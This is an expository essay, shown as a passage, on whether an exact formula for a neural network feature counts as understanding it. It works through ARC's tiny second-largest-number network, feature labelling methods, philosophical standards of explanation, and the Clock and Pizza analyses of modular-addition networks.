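# Whether an exact mathematical description of a neural network feature amounts to understanding it

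## Features, labels and exact descriptions

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. A training process adjusts those numbers, instead of a programmer writing instructions for the task. Most current AI systems, including chatbots and image recognisers, run on neural networks. The people who build a network choose its structure and training procedure, but not the method it ends up using, and they usually cannot say what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to identify the method by studying the numbers inside the network as well as its outputs.

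Researchers usually describe a neural network's internal quantities in plain words. For example, one quantity goes up when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and another when a piece of code contains an error. Some quantities have no everyday name, and for a few of these researchers can offer a formula, a geometric shape or a proof instead. A correct formula can still confuse its reader, so it is an open question whether someone who receives one of these descriptions understands the quantity.

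### What is inside a network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has published a collection of tiny networks, and one of them is small enough to write out. As ARC's *AlgZoo* describes it, this network takes in ten numbers, one after another, and has to pick out the position of the second-largest. It keeps a running state of sixteen numbers, all zero at the start. At each new input it computes

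new state = ReLU(A × old state + B × new input)

and after the tenth input it computes ten scores, one for each position:

scores = C × final state

The position with the highest score is the network's answer. The tables A, B and C contain 432 numbers in all, called *weights*. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed. The sixteen numbers in the state are *activations*, which change with every input, and each of the sixteen places is a *neuron*. *ReLU* keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, all the multiplications would combine into one weighted sum, which cannot find the second-largest of ten numbers.

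A *layer* multiplies its input by weights and then applies ReLU. ARC's network applies the same layer ten times. A large language model uses many different layers and also moves information from one word to another, but the basic step is similar.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory while it runs, and its features to the variables in that memory. A reverse engineer looking at raw memory has to work out where each variable begins and ends, and then what it represents.

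A single neuron often responds to more than one feature. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. From a layer of 512 neurons, Anthropic obtained more than 4,000 patterns, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language.

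Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for a representation of some concept that humans can interpret, but allow that a network may also use concepts with no natural human description. Olah finds a human-centred definition unsatisfying because it excludes, by definition, the features people do not understand. He is also dissatisfied with counting any function of the input as a feature, because a detector for "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as a detector for cars. Here, a *feature* is a quantity that a network computes internally and uses, whether or not people have a word for it, since a question about nameless features requires a definition that includes them.

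### How features get their labels

A *label* is a short description of a feature in ordinary language. Researchers usually write one by collecting the inputs on which the feature is most active and looking for what they have in common. When there are millions of features, they have a language model do this. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the networks they were studying and recorded when each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a language model forty short excerpts with the activating words marked and asked for an interpretation. They tested the interpretation by giving it to a scoring model, which had to guess which excerpts in a mixed set activate the feature. They estimated that interpreting a million features would cost $200. The prompt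 in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) includes ten of the strongest examples and fifteen on which the feature is inactive, and limits the explanation to under twenty words.

Such labels are easy to produce and often useful, but they can be flawed, most commonly by being vague. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features labelled by human experts and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, spread over 18 layers of two language models. It may well be true of all 101, but a reader who knows only the label cannot tell which feature it refers to. McCann calculates that the average label in the collection narrows the choice to about seven features. The usual scoring test cannot detect this problem because it checks only whether a label predicts when its own feature is active,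 not whether the label fits other features equally well. To guard against vague labels, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its automatic judge to be wary of explanations such as "things" and "important words".

A label can also fit the strongest activations and miss the rest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations are on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones are also on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues reasonably argue that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does. Still, the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the top of the feature's range. Labels can instead be based on examples from the whole range, but Paulo and colleagues found that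 these can be too broad to mean much.

The label also depends on which texts are searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the neuron's top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia they were about events on particular dates, and in a collection of novels they described people pulling documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone who had searched only one collection would have been confident in a wrong label. The same exercise on 33 randomly chosen directions found a pattern that both annotators could see in 27 of them, about the same rate as for real neurons. Top examples that share a clear pattern are therefore weak evidence that a feature exists.

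Some features may have no good label. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers may be able to locate a feature, measure it, change it and record what happens to the output, yet still be unable to say what distinction it draws. Their formal argument is that there are more possible distinctions over a network's internal states than finite human descriptions. This shows only that unnameable features are possible, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks contain and use any. In a milder case, Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that has no simple description in terms of the input, although it can easily be described by its effect, which is to make the model produce words to do with reputation.

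Some newer methods skip the examples and train a language model to describe activations directly. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that one such method produces readable, informative explanations that also contain demonstrably false claims about the input text. Further training does not make the false claims rarer.

### A formula in place of a label

ARC's network shows what the alternative looks like. Its researchers picked out a group of neurons that work largely by themselves, and one member of the group, neuron 7, has this description:

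The value of neuron 7 is *m* minus the latest input, where *m* is the largest input so far, or zero if every input so far is negative.

If the inputs are 2, 5 and 3, then *m* is 5 and the neuron's value is 2. The value is zero whenever the latest input is a new maximum above zero, and otherwise it is how far the latest input falls below *m*. Traders call something very close to this a drawdown, but ordinary English has no word for it.

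The formula can be derived from the weights in a few steps. Neurons 2 and 4 in the same group always add up to *m*, the largest input so far. When a new input *x* arrives, the weights leading into neuron 7 add those two values and subtract *x*, so neuron 7 computes ReLU(*m* − *x*). If *x* is below *m*, the maximum stays at *m* and the result is *m* − *x*. If *x* is above *m*, *x* becomes the new maximum and the result is zero. In both cases, the result is the new maximum minus the latest input. Similar reasoning shows that neurons 2 and 4 add up to the new maximum at the next step, and at every step after that.

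Suppose someone labelled neuron 7 in the usual way, by looking at its strongest examples. These would be sequences with a high number somewhere and a very low one at the end, so "ends on a low number" would be a sensible label. But the neuron's value is 2 for the sequence 3, 1 and only 1 for the sequence 0, −1, which ends on a lower number. The formula gives the correct value for both, and it does not depend on which examples someone collected.

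An *exact description* is a formal statement from which anyone can compute the feature's value without error for every input in a stated range. It can be an equation, a short program, or a shape together with a rule for placing inputs on it. For example, Pierucci and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models. ARC read Neuron 7's weights as 1 and −1, but they are only close to those values, so the formula is exact for a copy of the network with rounded weights and approximate for the trained network.

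### The exact description that was there all along

Before ARC's researchers studied neuron 7, they already had an exact description of it in the equation for the state with the weights filled in. That equation gives the neuron's value for any input sequence. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has the same sort of description, made up of the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet up to its middle layer and the weights of the autoencoder that picks out the feature. Every feature of every network has such a description. The weights are even more exact than ARC's formula, which is slightly wrong about the trained network.

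Researchers don't generally treat reading a network's weights as understanding it. Anthropic's researchers write that they know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but do not know why it produces the behaviour they see. Olah calls the parameters a finite description of the network, but adds the condition "if we can somehow understand them". If an exact description were enough, interpretability research would be unnecessary, because the weights already provide one. Understanding must therefore require something more, though it is unclear what.

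Comparing the two descriptions of neuron 7 suggests what understanding might require beyond exactness. One candidate is compression, since the formula takes two lines while the weights fill a table. A person can also work out the formula in their head. Its terms, "largest so far" and "latest", have meanings independent of the network, which matters if Olah is right that a statement like y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y are. The formula also makes it easy to see that shuffling all the inputs before the latest one changes nothing. This holds for infinitely many inputs and follows from the weights too, but hardly anyone would see it there.

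Neuron 7's description has all of these advantages, so we cannot tell from this example which of them matter for understanding. In harder cases, a description has some of them but not others. A feature may have an exact description that is as long as the computation it describes, so that reading it is no easier than tracing the network step by step. Another may have a short description that uses mathematics few auditors know, where an *auditor* is a person who must judge a network from someone else's description. For some features, the only known exact description is the network's own function, written out again.

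### One feature or the whole network

Researchers can have formulas for some of a network's neurons without understanding the network, as ARC's results show. Its researchers found approximate formulas for five of the sixteen neurons in the network that picks the second-largest number. Most of the other eleven have dense connections that make them hard to describe this way, and the small errors in the formulas grow as the neurons get more complicated. The researchers also built a 22-neuron network on the same idea, which gets 99% of sequences right, against 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design, so they don't know whether it does the task the same way. ARC counts the trained network as not understood, because nobody has used these findings to explain adequately why it is right as often as it is. The largest network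 in the collection that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

Researchers can also explain a network's accuracy without giving any neuron a meaning. ARC's researchers did this for their smallest example, a network with ten weights that picks the smaller of two numbers. They divided the possible inputs into six regions and checked each one, explaining the network's accuracy down to an error rate of about 1 in 13,000.

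*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million autoencoder features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Exact formulas for all 16 million features would not have recovered the lost performance.

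## Decide what would count as understanding

Exactness is not enough for understanding, so an auditor who receives a formula needs another standard to judge it by. Philosophers of science have proposed several, mostly with physics or biology in mind, where researchers start with observations and hope to arrive at equations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability reverses this order. Its researchers start with the equations and do experiments to find out what they amount to. They know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly and can set any activation to any value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who knows all the particles and forces in the universe and can move each atom at will, though such a physicist might still be unable to explain the weather.

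A test of understanding that works well for people who lack an exact description may be far too easy for people who begin with one. Two descriptions from ARC's network make good test cases. One is the full set of weights, and the other is the formula for neuron 7, which is the largest input so far (or zero) minus the latest.

### Compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin thinks of a theory as a computer program that calculates the facts, and he measures its complexity by the program's length in bits. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin (2005) writes that "Understanding is compression!" and holds that a theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than what it explains. For any finite set of facts, someone can write a program that simply contains the facts and prints them. That program gets every fact right, but Chaitin does not count it as an explanation because it is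 as long as the facts.

Chaitin traces the idea to Leibniz, who noticed in 1686 that for any finite set of points, some equation passes through all of them, though the equation will be extremely complex if the points are random. In 1932 Hermann Weyl concluded that if laws can be as complex as you like, there is always a law, so the concept of a law becomes empty.

Whether a set of weights passes this test depends on which facts the theory has to explain. The weights are a very good theory of the network's answers, since 432 numbers determine the answer for every possible sequence of ten inputs. But if the weights are themselves the facts to be explained, listing them is the sort of theory Chaitin rejects. An auditor who wants to know how the network works already has the weights, so it makes more sense to treat them as what needs explaining.

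The formula passes either way. Neuron 7's value depends on tables A and B, which contain 272 numbers, or about 8,700 bits at 32 bits per number. In Python, the formula is `max(0,*x)-x[-1]`, which is 15 characters, or 120 bits. This comparison slightly overstates the formula's advantage, because it ignores the small errors from rounding the weights and because Python already defines `max`, but the gap is still large.

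But a short description can still be unhelpful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report a similar view from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, that people understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that compresses the observations and lets them reproduce the data or predict more of it. They point out that a zip file compresses a document but doesn't obviously make it easier to understand, so they say that explanations are the compressions that facilitate understanding. This is plausible, but it can't define understanding because it uses the word. An auditor who relies on compression therefore needs another test to tell a helpful short description from a zip file. The auditor can also usually know only that one description is shorter than another, because Chaitin's theorems limit when anyone can prove that a program is the shortest possible.

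### Foreseeing the result without calculating it

The physicist Richard Feynman argues that understanding the equations of physics "mathematically inside out" is not enough to understand physics (quoted in the blog *physics by seat of pants*, 2009). He prefers Paul Dirac's test, which is that you understand an equation if you can work out what its solutions are like without solving it. He calls physical understanding "completely unmathematical, imprecise and inexact", but says a physicist cannot do without it.

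The philosopher Henk de Regt has turned this idea into a criterion for scientific theories. By his criterion, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, in qualitative terms, "without performing exact calculations" (quoted in Chirimuuta, 2020, *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*). De Regt and his co-author Dennis Dieks contrast such a theory with an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly but gives its users no feeling for where the predictions come from. They don't think an oracle would be a scientific theory.

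Neuron 7's formula does well on this test. A reader can see at a glance that the value is never negative, and that one huge input will keep the value high until another input comes close to it. The weights do badly, at least for most readers. Chirimuuta reports that the theoretical neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli applied the same test to the people who build advanced neural networks and concluded that these builders do not understand their networks, because they cannot describe what a network will do under different conditions without running it.

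The qualification "for most readers" matters. De Regt and Dieks (2003) argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that which theories are intelligible depends on context and can change over time. According to a review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, the crucial part of that context is scientists' skills. ARC's researchers worked out the formula for neuron 7 by looking at the weights, so that part of the table was intelligible to them. A formula in specialised mathematics may likewise be intelligible to the person who derived it but useless to the auditor who receives it. On this standard, calling a feature "understood" makes sense only if we specify who understands it.

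### Answering what-if questions

Another tradition, which Chirimuuta takes from the philosopher James Woodward, links explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose the largest of ten inputs is 6 and the fourth is 1. The formula for neuron 7 immediately shows that if the fourth had been 9, the neuron's value would have been 3 higher, because the maximum would have risen from 6 to 9 and the latest input would have stayed the same.

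Anyone with the weights can answer this question too, by changing the input and running the calculation again. Chirimuuta accepts that a neural network passes the test on a loose reading. On a stricter reading, an explanation has to make explicit how one thing depends on another, and a network that only produces the new answer would fail. She leaves open which reading is right. The strict one is surely more useful to an auditor, since a description that nobody can read would pass the loose one.

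A formula can give a feature's exact value for every input and still leave out the mechanism. The weights are therefore more useful for what-if questions about changes to the network instead of its input. For example, the formula can't show what would happen to neuron 7 if someone switched off neuron 4, because it doesn't mention neuron 4. To answer that, a reader needs the derivation, in which neurons 2 and 4 together supply the maximum.

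Neither description explains why the network computes this quantity rather than another. Chirimuuta puts great weight on such questions. The formula shows that neuron 7 tracks how far the latest input has fallen below the maximum, but not why tracking this would help a network find the second-largest number.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, the philosophers Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner combine several of these ideas. They argue that people grasp a phenomenon to the extent that they can make rough predictions about it without exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it in detail, and intervene on it (or at least describe how one would). They follow Catherine Elgin and Alison Hills in treating grasp as a matter of degree. This seems right for neuron 7. Someone with only the formula understands fairly well what the neuron computes, less well how it does so, and hardly at all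 what it is for.

### Working through the model by hand

Computer scientists who study interpretability have a more practical standard, which Lipton (2016) calls *simulatability* in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. Researchers still use this standard. For instance, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to methods that search for short mathematical expressions, on the grounds that a person can inspect a short expression directly.

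Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human abilities are so limited that people could disagree about it by several orders of magnitude at most. He uses this to argue against the common belief that some types of model are interpretable by nature. A weighted sum with enough terms, or a long enough list of rules, can be harder to follow than a small neural network. He also notes that a large model may need little work to make each prediction. A tree of yes-or-no questions with a million possible endpoints may need only twenty questions to reach one of them, so a person could easily follow any single prediction but never take in the whole tree.

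ARC's network is a borderline case. Computing one answer takes about 2,600 multiplications, which a person could do in around seven hours at ten seconds each. Evaluating the formula for neuron 7 takes a few seconds. At the same rate of multiplication, a person would need more than thirty thousand years to compute one word from a language model with a hundred billion weights that uses each weight once per word.

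The seven hours would probably not produce much understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a complete record of a network's calculation on some input is a formal proof of its output. They call this the "straightforward explanation", and say that it exists for every network but is typically neither concise nor illuminating. Someone who completes the calculation has checked one output and may have no idea what the next one will be. People can also understand a process without being able to carry it out, as most do with a program that puts a million names in alphabetical order. Simulatability is therefore a weak guide to understanding, although researchers can test it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* tested it with multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output.

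Lipton distinguishes simulatability from *decomposability*, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. This rules out models with obscure inputs, however short the model is, so a short formula whose inputs are other, unidentified features would fail. Neuron 7 passes because its inputs are ordinary numbers.

### Whether understanding requires truth

An auditor may have to choose between an accurate description that is hard to follow and a simple one that is partly false. Philosophers disagree about whether the simple one can provide understanding. *Factivists* hold that it cannot, because understanding rests on explanations that are at least approximately true. Elgin and Chirimuuta reject this. According to Chirimuuta, Elgin holds that models with false assumptions are often "true enough" for certain purposes, including helping people understand something.

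Chirimuuta's main example is a family of programs that read intended arm movements from the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, so that patients can operate a robotic limb or a cursor. An early method from 1986 assumes that each brain cell has a preferred direction, and that its firing rate depends on the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended movement. To predict the movement, the program gives each cell an arrow in its preferred direction, with a longer arrow for faster firing, and adds up the arrows. If a "down" cell is firing strongly and a "left" cell moderately, anyone can see that the arm will go down and somewhat to the left.

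Typical cells do not follow the cosine rule, and their preferred directions are not evenly spread, so both of the method's main assumptions are false. Researchers used a model of this kind for nearly three decades anyway. Later programs that use neural networks let people reach targets faster and are less affected by day-to-day changes in the cells, but their builders cannot describe the relationship between firing and movement that the networks have learned.

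Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in vision research. Simple models, in which a cell adds up the light in one region and subtracts the light in another, predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail on photographs. Neural networks do much better. One network trained only on responses to video static predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well. She concludes that in this area of neuroscience, scientists have to trade understanding for accurate prediction.

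Chirimuuta argues that the problem would remain even if researchers could write down the equations inside these networks. The equations, she says, would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old models, and a neuroscientist who looked at them would get no sense of how changing one variable affects the rest. If she is right, an auditor given an exact description of a complicated feature would often know what function the network computes without being any better at predicting the results.

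Crook and Kästner think Chirimuuta conflates how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand the phenomenon it represents. They illustrate this with an imaginary system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model is the sum of two predictors, which he can calculate perfectly in his head. Alice's model contains good approximations of all five factors, each with its own multiplier. She sometimes mixes up the multipliers and always leaves out the fifth factor. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, so Crook and Kästner say she understands the system better, even though Bob understands his model better than she understands hers.

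The distinction is good, but the example doesn't settle the dispute. Alice's only advantage is that she predicts more accurately, and Chirimuuta's argument is that people can predict accurately without understanding. Crook and Kästner also have other abilities in mind, and they accept that whether complex models deepen understanding is an empirical question. They usefully point out that neural networks are opaque partly because training doesn't supply an explanation of what the network has learned, and partly because the explanation may be complicated once someone finds it. An exact description supplies the missing explanation but may not make it any simpler.

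In interpretability, the network is the phenomenon and the description is the model, so the weights are like a version of Alice's model with so many terms that she forgets nearly all of them. The formula for neuron 7 is much closer to the ideal. It is slightly inaccurate, and so strictly false, for the trained network, but most factivists could accept it as approximately true. The harder cases are simplifications that work on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones, as the simple models of vision did when researchers moved from bars to photographs. These may be true enough for teaching or forming hypotheses, but they are much less suitable for an auditor, who often worries about unusual inputs in particular.

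### What makes a good explanation of a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to write down a standard for interpretability itself. They count an explanation as valid if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the network and not the software around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It traces causes step by step without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

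They also want explanations to be *explanatorily faithful*, meaning the intermediate values in the explanation closely match the network's own activations at each layer. Matching the outputs is not enough. ARC's hand-built network of 22 neurons gets nearly all the answers right but may not work the way the trained network does.

The weights meet all of these requirements. To explain what is wrong with them, Ayonrinde and Jaburi need an account of what makes one valid explanation better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper, give a long list of virtues from the philosophy of science. They consider three of them most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, success in predicting data that was not available when someone came up with the explanation, and being *hard to vary*. They take the last idea from the physicist David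 Deutsch and define it with a score:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. One measure of complexity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. Neuron 7's formula seems to pass, since replacing "latest input" with "first input" would make it wrong almost everywhere. The weights probably fail, because dropping the last digit of one weight would shorten the description and barely change what the network does.

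The score is less helpful for comparing the formula with the weights directly. Suppose correcting the formula's small errors takes 2 bits per observation. The weights need no corrections but are about 8,600 bits longer, so they would have the better score after roughly 4,300 observations. Researchers can make as many observations of a network as they like by running it, so an exact description, however long, will eventually score better than a slightly inaccurate one.

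The solution is to decide in advance how much error matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that a neural network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision". They add that the right scale depends on what the explanation is for, and that someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system will need more precision than someone who only wants to steer it. If an auditor can tolerate errors as large as the formula's, the formula needs no corrections and is preferable because it is shorter.

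Even a short and faithful explanation is no use if people cannot grasp the concepts in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if it matters to the network's computation and nobody could translate it into terms that humans understand. They think interpretability can succeed only if networks contain few such concepts. "Explanatory Optimism" is their name for the conjecture that people can understand most or all of what is important in a network's behaviour. They leave arguments for it to future work.

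An auditor can turn each standard into a test, and the verdicts on ARC's network differ:

| Standard | Test | The network's weights | The formula for neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Is the description much shorter than what it describes? | No, if the weights are what needs explaining | Yes |
| Intelligibility | Can this reader foresee typical results without calculating? | Rarely | Yes |
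| What-if questions | Can the reader say what would change, and why? | What would change, but only by calculating | Yes for inputs, no for changes inside the network |
| Simulatability | Can a person work through every step in reasonable time? | About seven hours per answer | A few seconds |
| Explanatory faithfulness | Do the intermediate values match the network's own? | Exactly | Closely, if the derivation comes with it |
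| Hard to vary | Would every small edit make the description worse? | Probably not | Apparently |

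## Check what the formula is exact about

ARC's formula for neuron 7 is exact only for a copy of the network with rounded weights, so anyone given an "exact" formula should ask what it describes exactly. It might describe the network's outputs, the steps that produce them, or the behaviour of an idealised network that nobody has trained.

This is easiest to check in a small network that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock. The task is completely known, researchers can test the network on every possible input, and several teams have studied such networks since 2023.

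### Addition on a circle

On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. Most of these networks do the same kind of sum on a clock with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 is 11. The network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and 58, computes a score for each possible answer *c*, and outputs the answer with the highest score. The trained networks usually get all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs right.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network for a clock with 113 hours. They found that it first turns each number into a point on a circle, by computing cos(*ka*) and sin(*ka*) for the number *a*. Here *k* is a whole number, called the frequency, times 2π/113. At frequency 14, for example, adding 1 to *a* moves the point 14/113 of the way around the circle. The network uses five frequencies, and at each one it combines the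 two points with school trigonometry to give answer *c* the score

cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. A single wave also gives some wrong answers nearly as high a score, but the five waves peak together only at the correct answer.

The sum of these waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss (a measure of error) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So the formula captures the part of the scores that matters for the task, but it can't be exactly what the network computes, because the formula's scores give a lower loss.

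Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm. They call the first one the Clock, because it adds two angles, and the second one the Pizza. The Pizza algorithm appears when the network can only average the two points. The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, at angle *k*(*a* + *b*)/2 (or directly opposite). Its distance from the centre is |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. The network then has to double the angle, and the score becomes

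|cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is a weakness because when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and every answer gets a score near zero. Using several frequencies reduces the problem, since a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't opposite on another.

The doubling happens in a middle layer of ReLU neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, object that Zhong and colleagues established it only by running the layer on all 3,481 inputs. A list of all the results is exact, but it compresses nothing and doesn't explain them. The objection is slightly harsh, because Zhong and colleagues did point out that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, which shows how a few ReLUs could double an angle. But in the trained network they analyzed, the sum for one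 circle has 44 ReLU terms with coefficients like 0.530 and −1.135. They plotted this sum next to a cosine and saw that the curves nearly matched, but didn't explain why the terms should add up to one.

### Each neuron as a rectangle

Yip and colleagues supply the explanation. Their main network has 512 neurons in its middle layer and uses four frequencies. Most neurons respond almost entirely to one frequency, so the neurons fall into four groups. Within a group, each neuron has its own angle φᵢ, called its phase. For inputs *a* and *b*, its value is proportional to

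ReLU(cos(*s* + φᵢ)), where *s* = *k*(*a* + *b*)/2

The factor |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| multiplies every neuron in the group equally, so we can leave it out for now. Each neuron then adds an amount proportional to cos(*kc* + 2φᵢ) to the score of each answer *c*. The 2 is a fact about the trained weights. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron's outgoing phase was almost exactly double its incoming phase.

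The group's total contribution to the score of *c* is therefore

Σ *w*ᵢ · ReLU(cos(*s* + φᵢ)) · cos(*kc* + 2φᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the neuron's overall strength. This has the same form as the schoolbook method of estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. The strength *w*ᵢ is the width of a rectangle and the rest is the height of the curve at φᵢ. With more and thinner rectangles, the sum approaches the true area, which is an integral over the full circle:

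∫ ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)) · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2*s* − *kc*)

Since 2*s* is *k*(*a* + *b*), the right-hand side is two-thirds of cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is the wave that the Pizza algorithm needs. The identity takes four steps to derive:

1. Write θ for *s* + φ and *D* for 2*s* − *kc*. The curve becomes ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − *D*). The integral still covers one full circle, and it doesn't matter where on the circle it starts.
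2. Expand the second factor: cos(2θ − *D*) = cos 2θ · cos *D* + sin 2θ · sin *D*.
3. Drop the sine term. ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ has opposite values there, so the contributions cancel.
4. Integrate what is left, which is cos *D* times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, because ReLU gives zero on the other half of the circle. Since cos 2θ = 1 − 2 sin² θ, the integral is sin θ − (2/3) sin³ θ evaluated between those limits. This is 1/3 − (−1/3) = 2/3.

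If cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2) is negative, the wave inside the ReLU flips upside down, which is the same as shifting it by half a period, so the integral doesn't change.

### A version with eight neurons

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it computes the sum rather than the integral. Suppose a group has only eight neurons, with phases 45° apart, so that each rectangle is π/4 ≈ 0.785 wide. For the score of the correct answer at frequency 1 on the 59-hour clock, *D* is zero and each rectangle has height ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ. The table gives the results for two different sums.

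| | *a* + *b* = 0 | *a* + *b* = 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles θ where the ReLU is above zero | 0°, 45°, −45° | about ±22.5° and ±67.5° |
| Heights of those rectangles | 1, 0, 0 | 0.653 twice, −0.271 twice |
| Sum of the heights | 1 | 0.765 |
| Area (sum × 0.785) | 0.785 | 0.601 |
| Exact integral | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The eight-neuron score is 18% too high for the first sum and 10% too low for the second. The errors for other sums fall in between. No single correction would fix this, because the error depends on where the neurons' phases fall relative to the input.

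The identity is therefore exact for an idealised network with infinitely many neurons spread evenly around the circle. For any network that someone could train, it is an approximation whose accuracy has to be measured.

### How close the trained network comes

Yip and colleagues measured the error of the rectangle sums in their main network by trying every input. The error was between 3% and 5% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency.

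This error has little to do with the number of neurons. At frequency 12 there are about 116 neurons, and the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054 radians. If those neurons were evenly spaced and equally strong, the error would be below 0.1%. But the gaps vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.049 radians, so the rectangles overlap in some places and leave holes in others. An auditor who knew only that the formula becomes exact for very wide networks might reasonably expect it to fit this network much more closely than it does.

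Yip and colleagues also wanted a guarantee that didn't rely on trying every input. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so inside a rectangle the curve can differ from its height at φᵢ by at most twice the distance from φᵢ. Adding up the worst case for every rectangle, plus an allowance for phases that aren't exactly doubled, limits the total error. The calculation doesn't involve *a*, *b* or *c*, so one pass through the neurons covers all inputs. (The amount of computation that such a guarantee takes can itself serve as a measure of understanding.)

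The guaranteed limit on the error is between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral. This improves on the 100% anyone could get by claiming that the layer always outputs zero, but it is more than ten times the measured error. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that "we don't completely understand numerical integration" as the network does it. In particular, they don't know how to account efficiently for how errors from overlaps and holes partly cancel.

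The guarantee also covers only part of the calculation. ReLU(*x*) equals |*x*|/2 + *x*/2, and the limits above apply only to the |*x*|/2 part. For the whole of ReLU at frequency 12, the best limit on the error is 0.55, which is worthless because simply assuming an output of zero gives an error of 0.42. A limit on the error in the network's final scores that neglects no terms is still future work.

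The pattern is common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, each neuron's incoming weights had the same main frequency as its outgoing weights. Those 100 networks contained 358 groups of neurons, and the measured errors were below 0.1 in 82% of the groups.

### Exact about the outputs

If a network gets all 3,481 pairs right, "The network outputs the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 59" describes its answers exactly. This description is short and easy to follow, but it would be equally true of a pocket calculator that gave the same answers, so it doesn't describe how the network computes them.

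The trigonometric formula can be uninformative in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, shows that a compact sum of waves reproduces the whole addition table for a clock of any size. This fact about addition holds whether or not anyone trains a network. According to the work, a network "need not implement this formula literally".

An auditor who chose between the Pizza and Clock formulas by how well they fit the outputs of Yip and colleagues' network would end up with the wrong algorithm. The Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the network's final scores and the Pizza formula for 86%, but the network can only average its two inputs, as in the Pizza algorithm.

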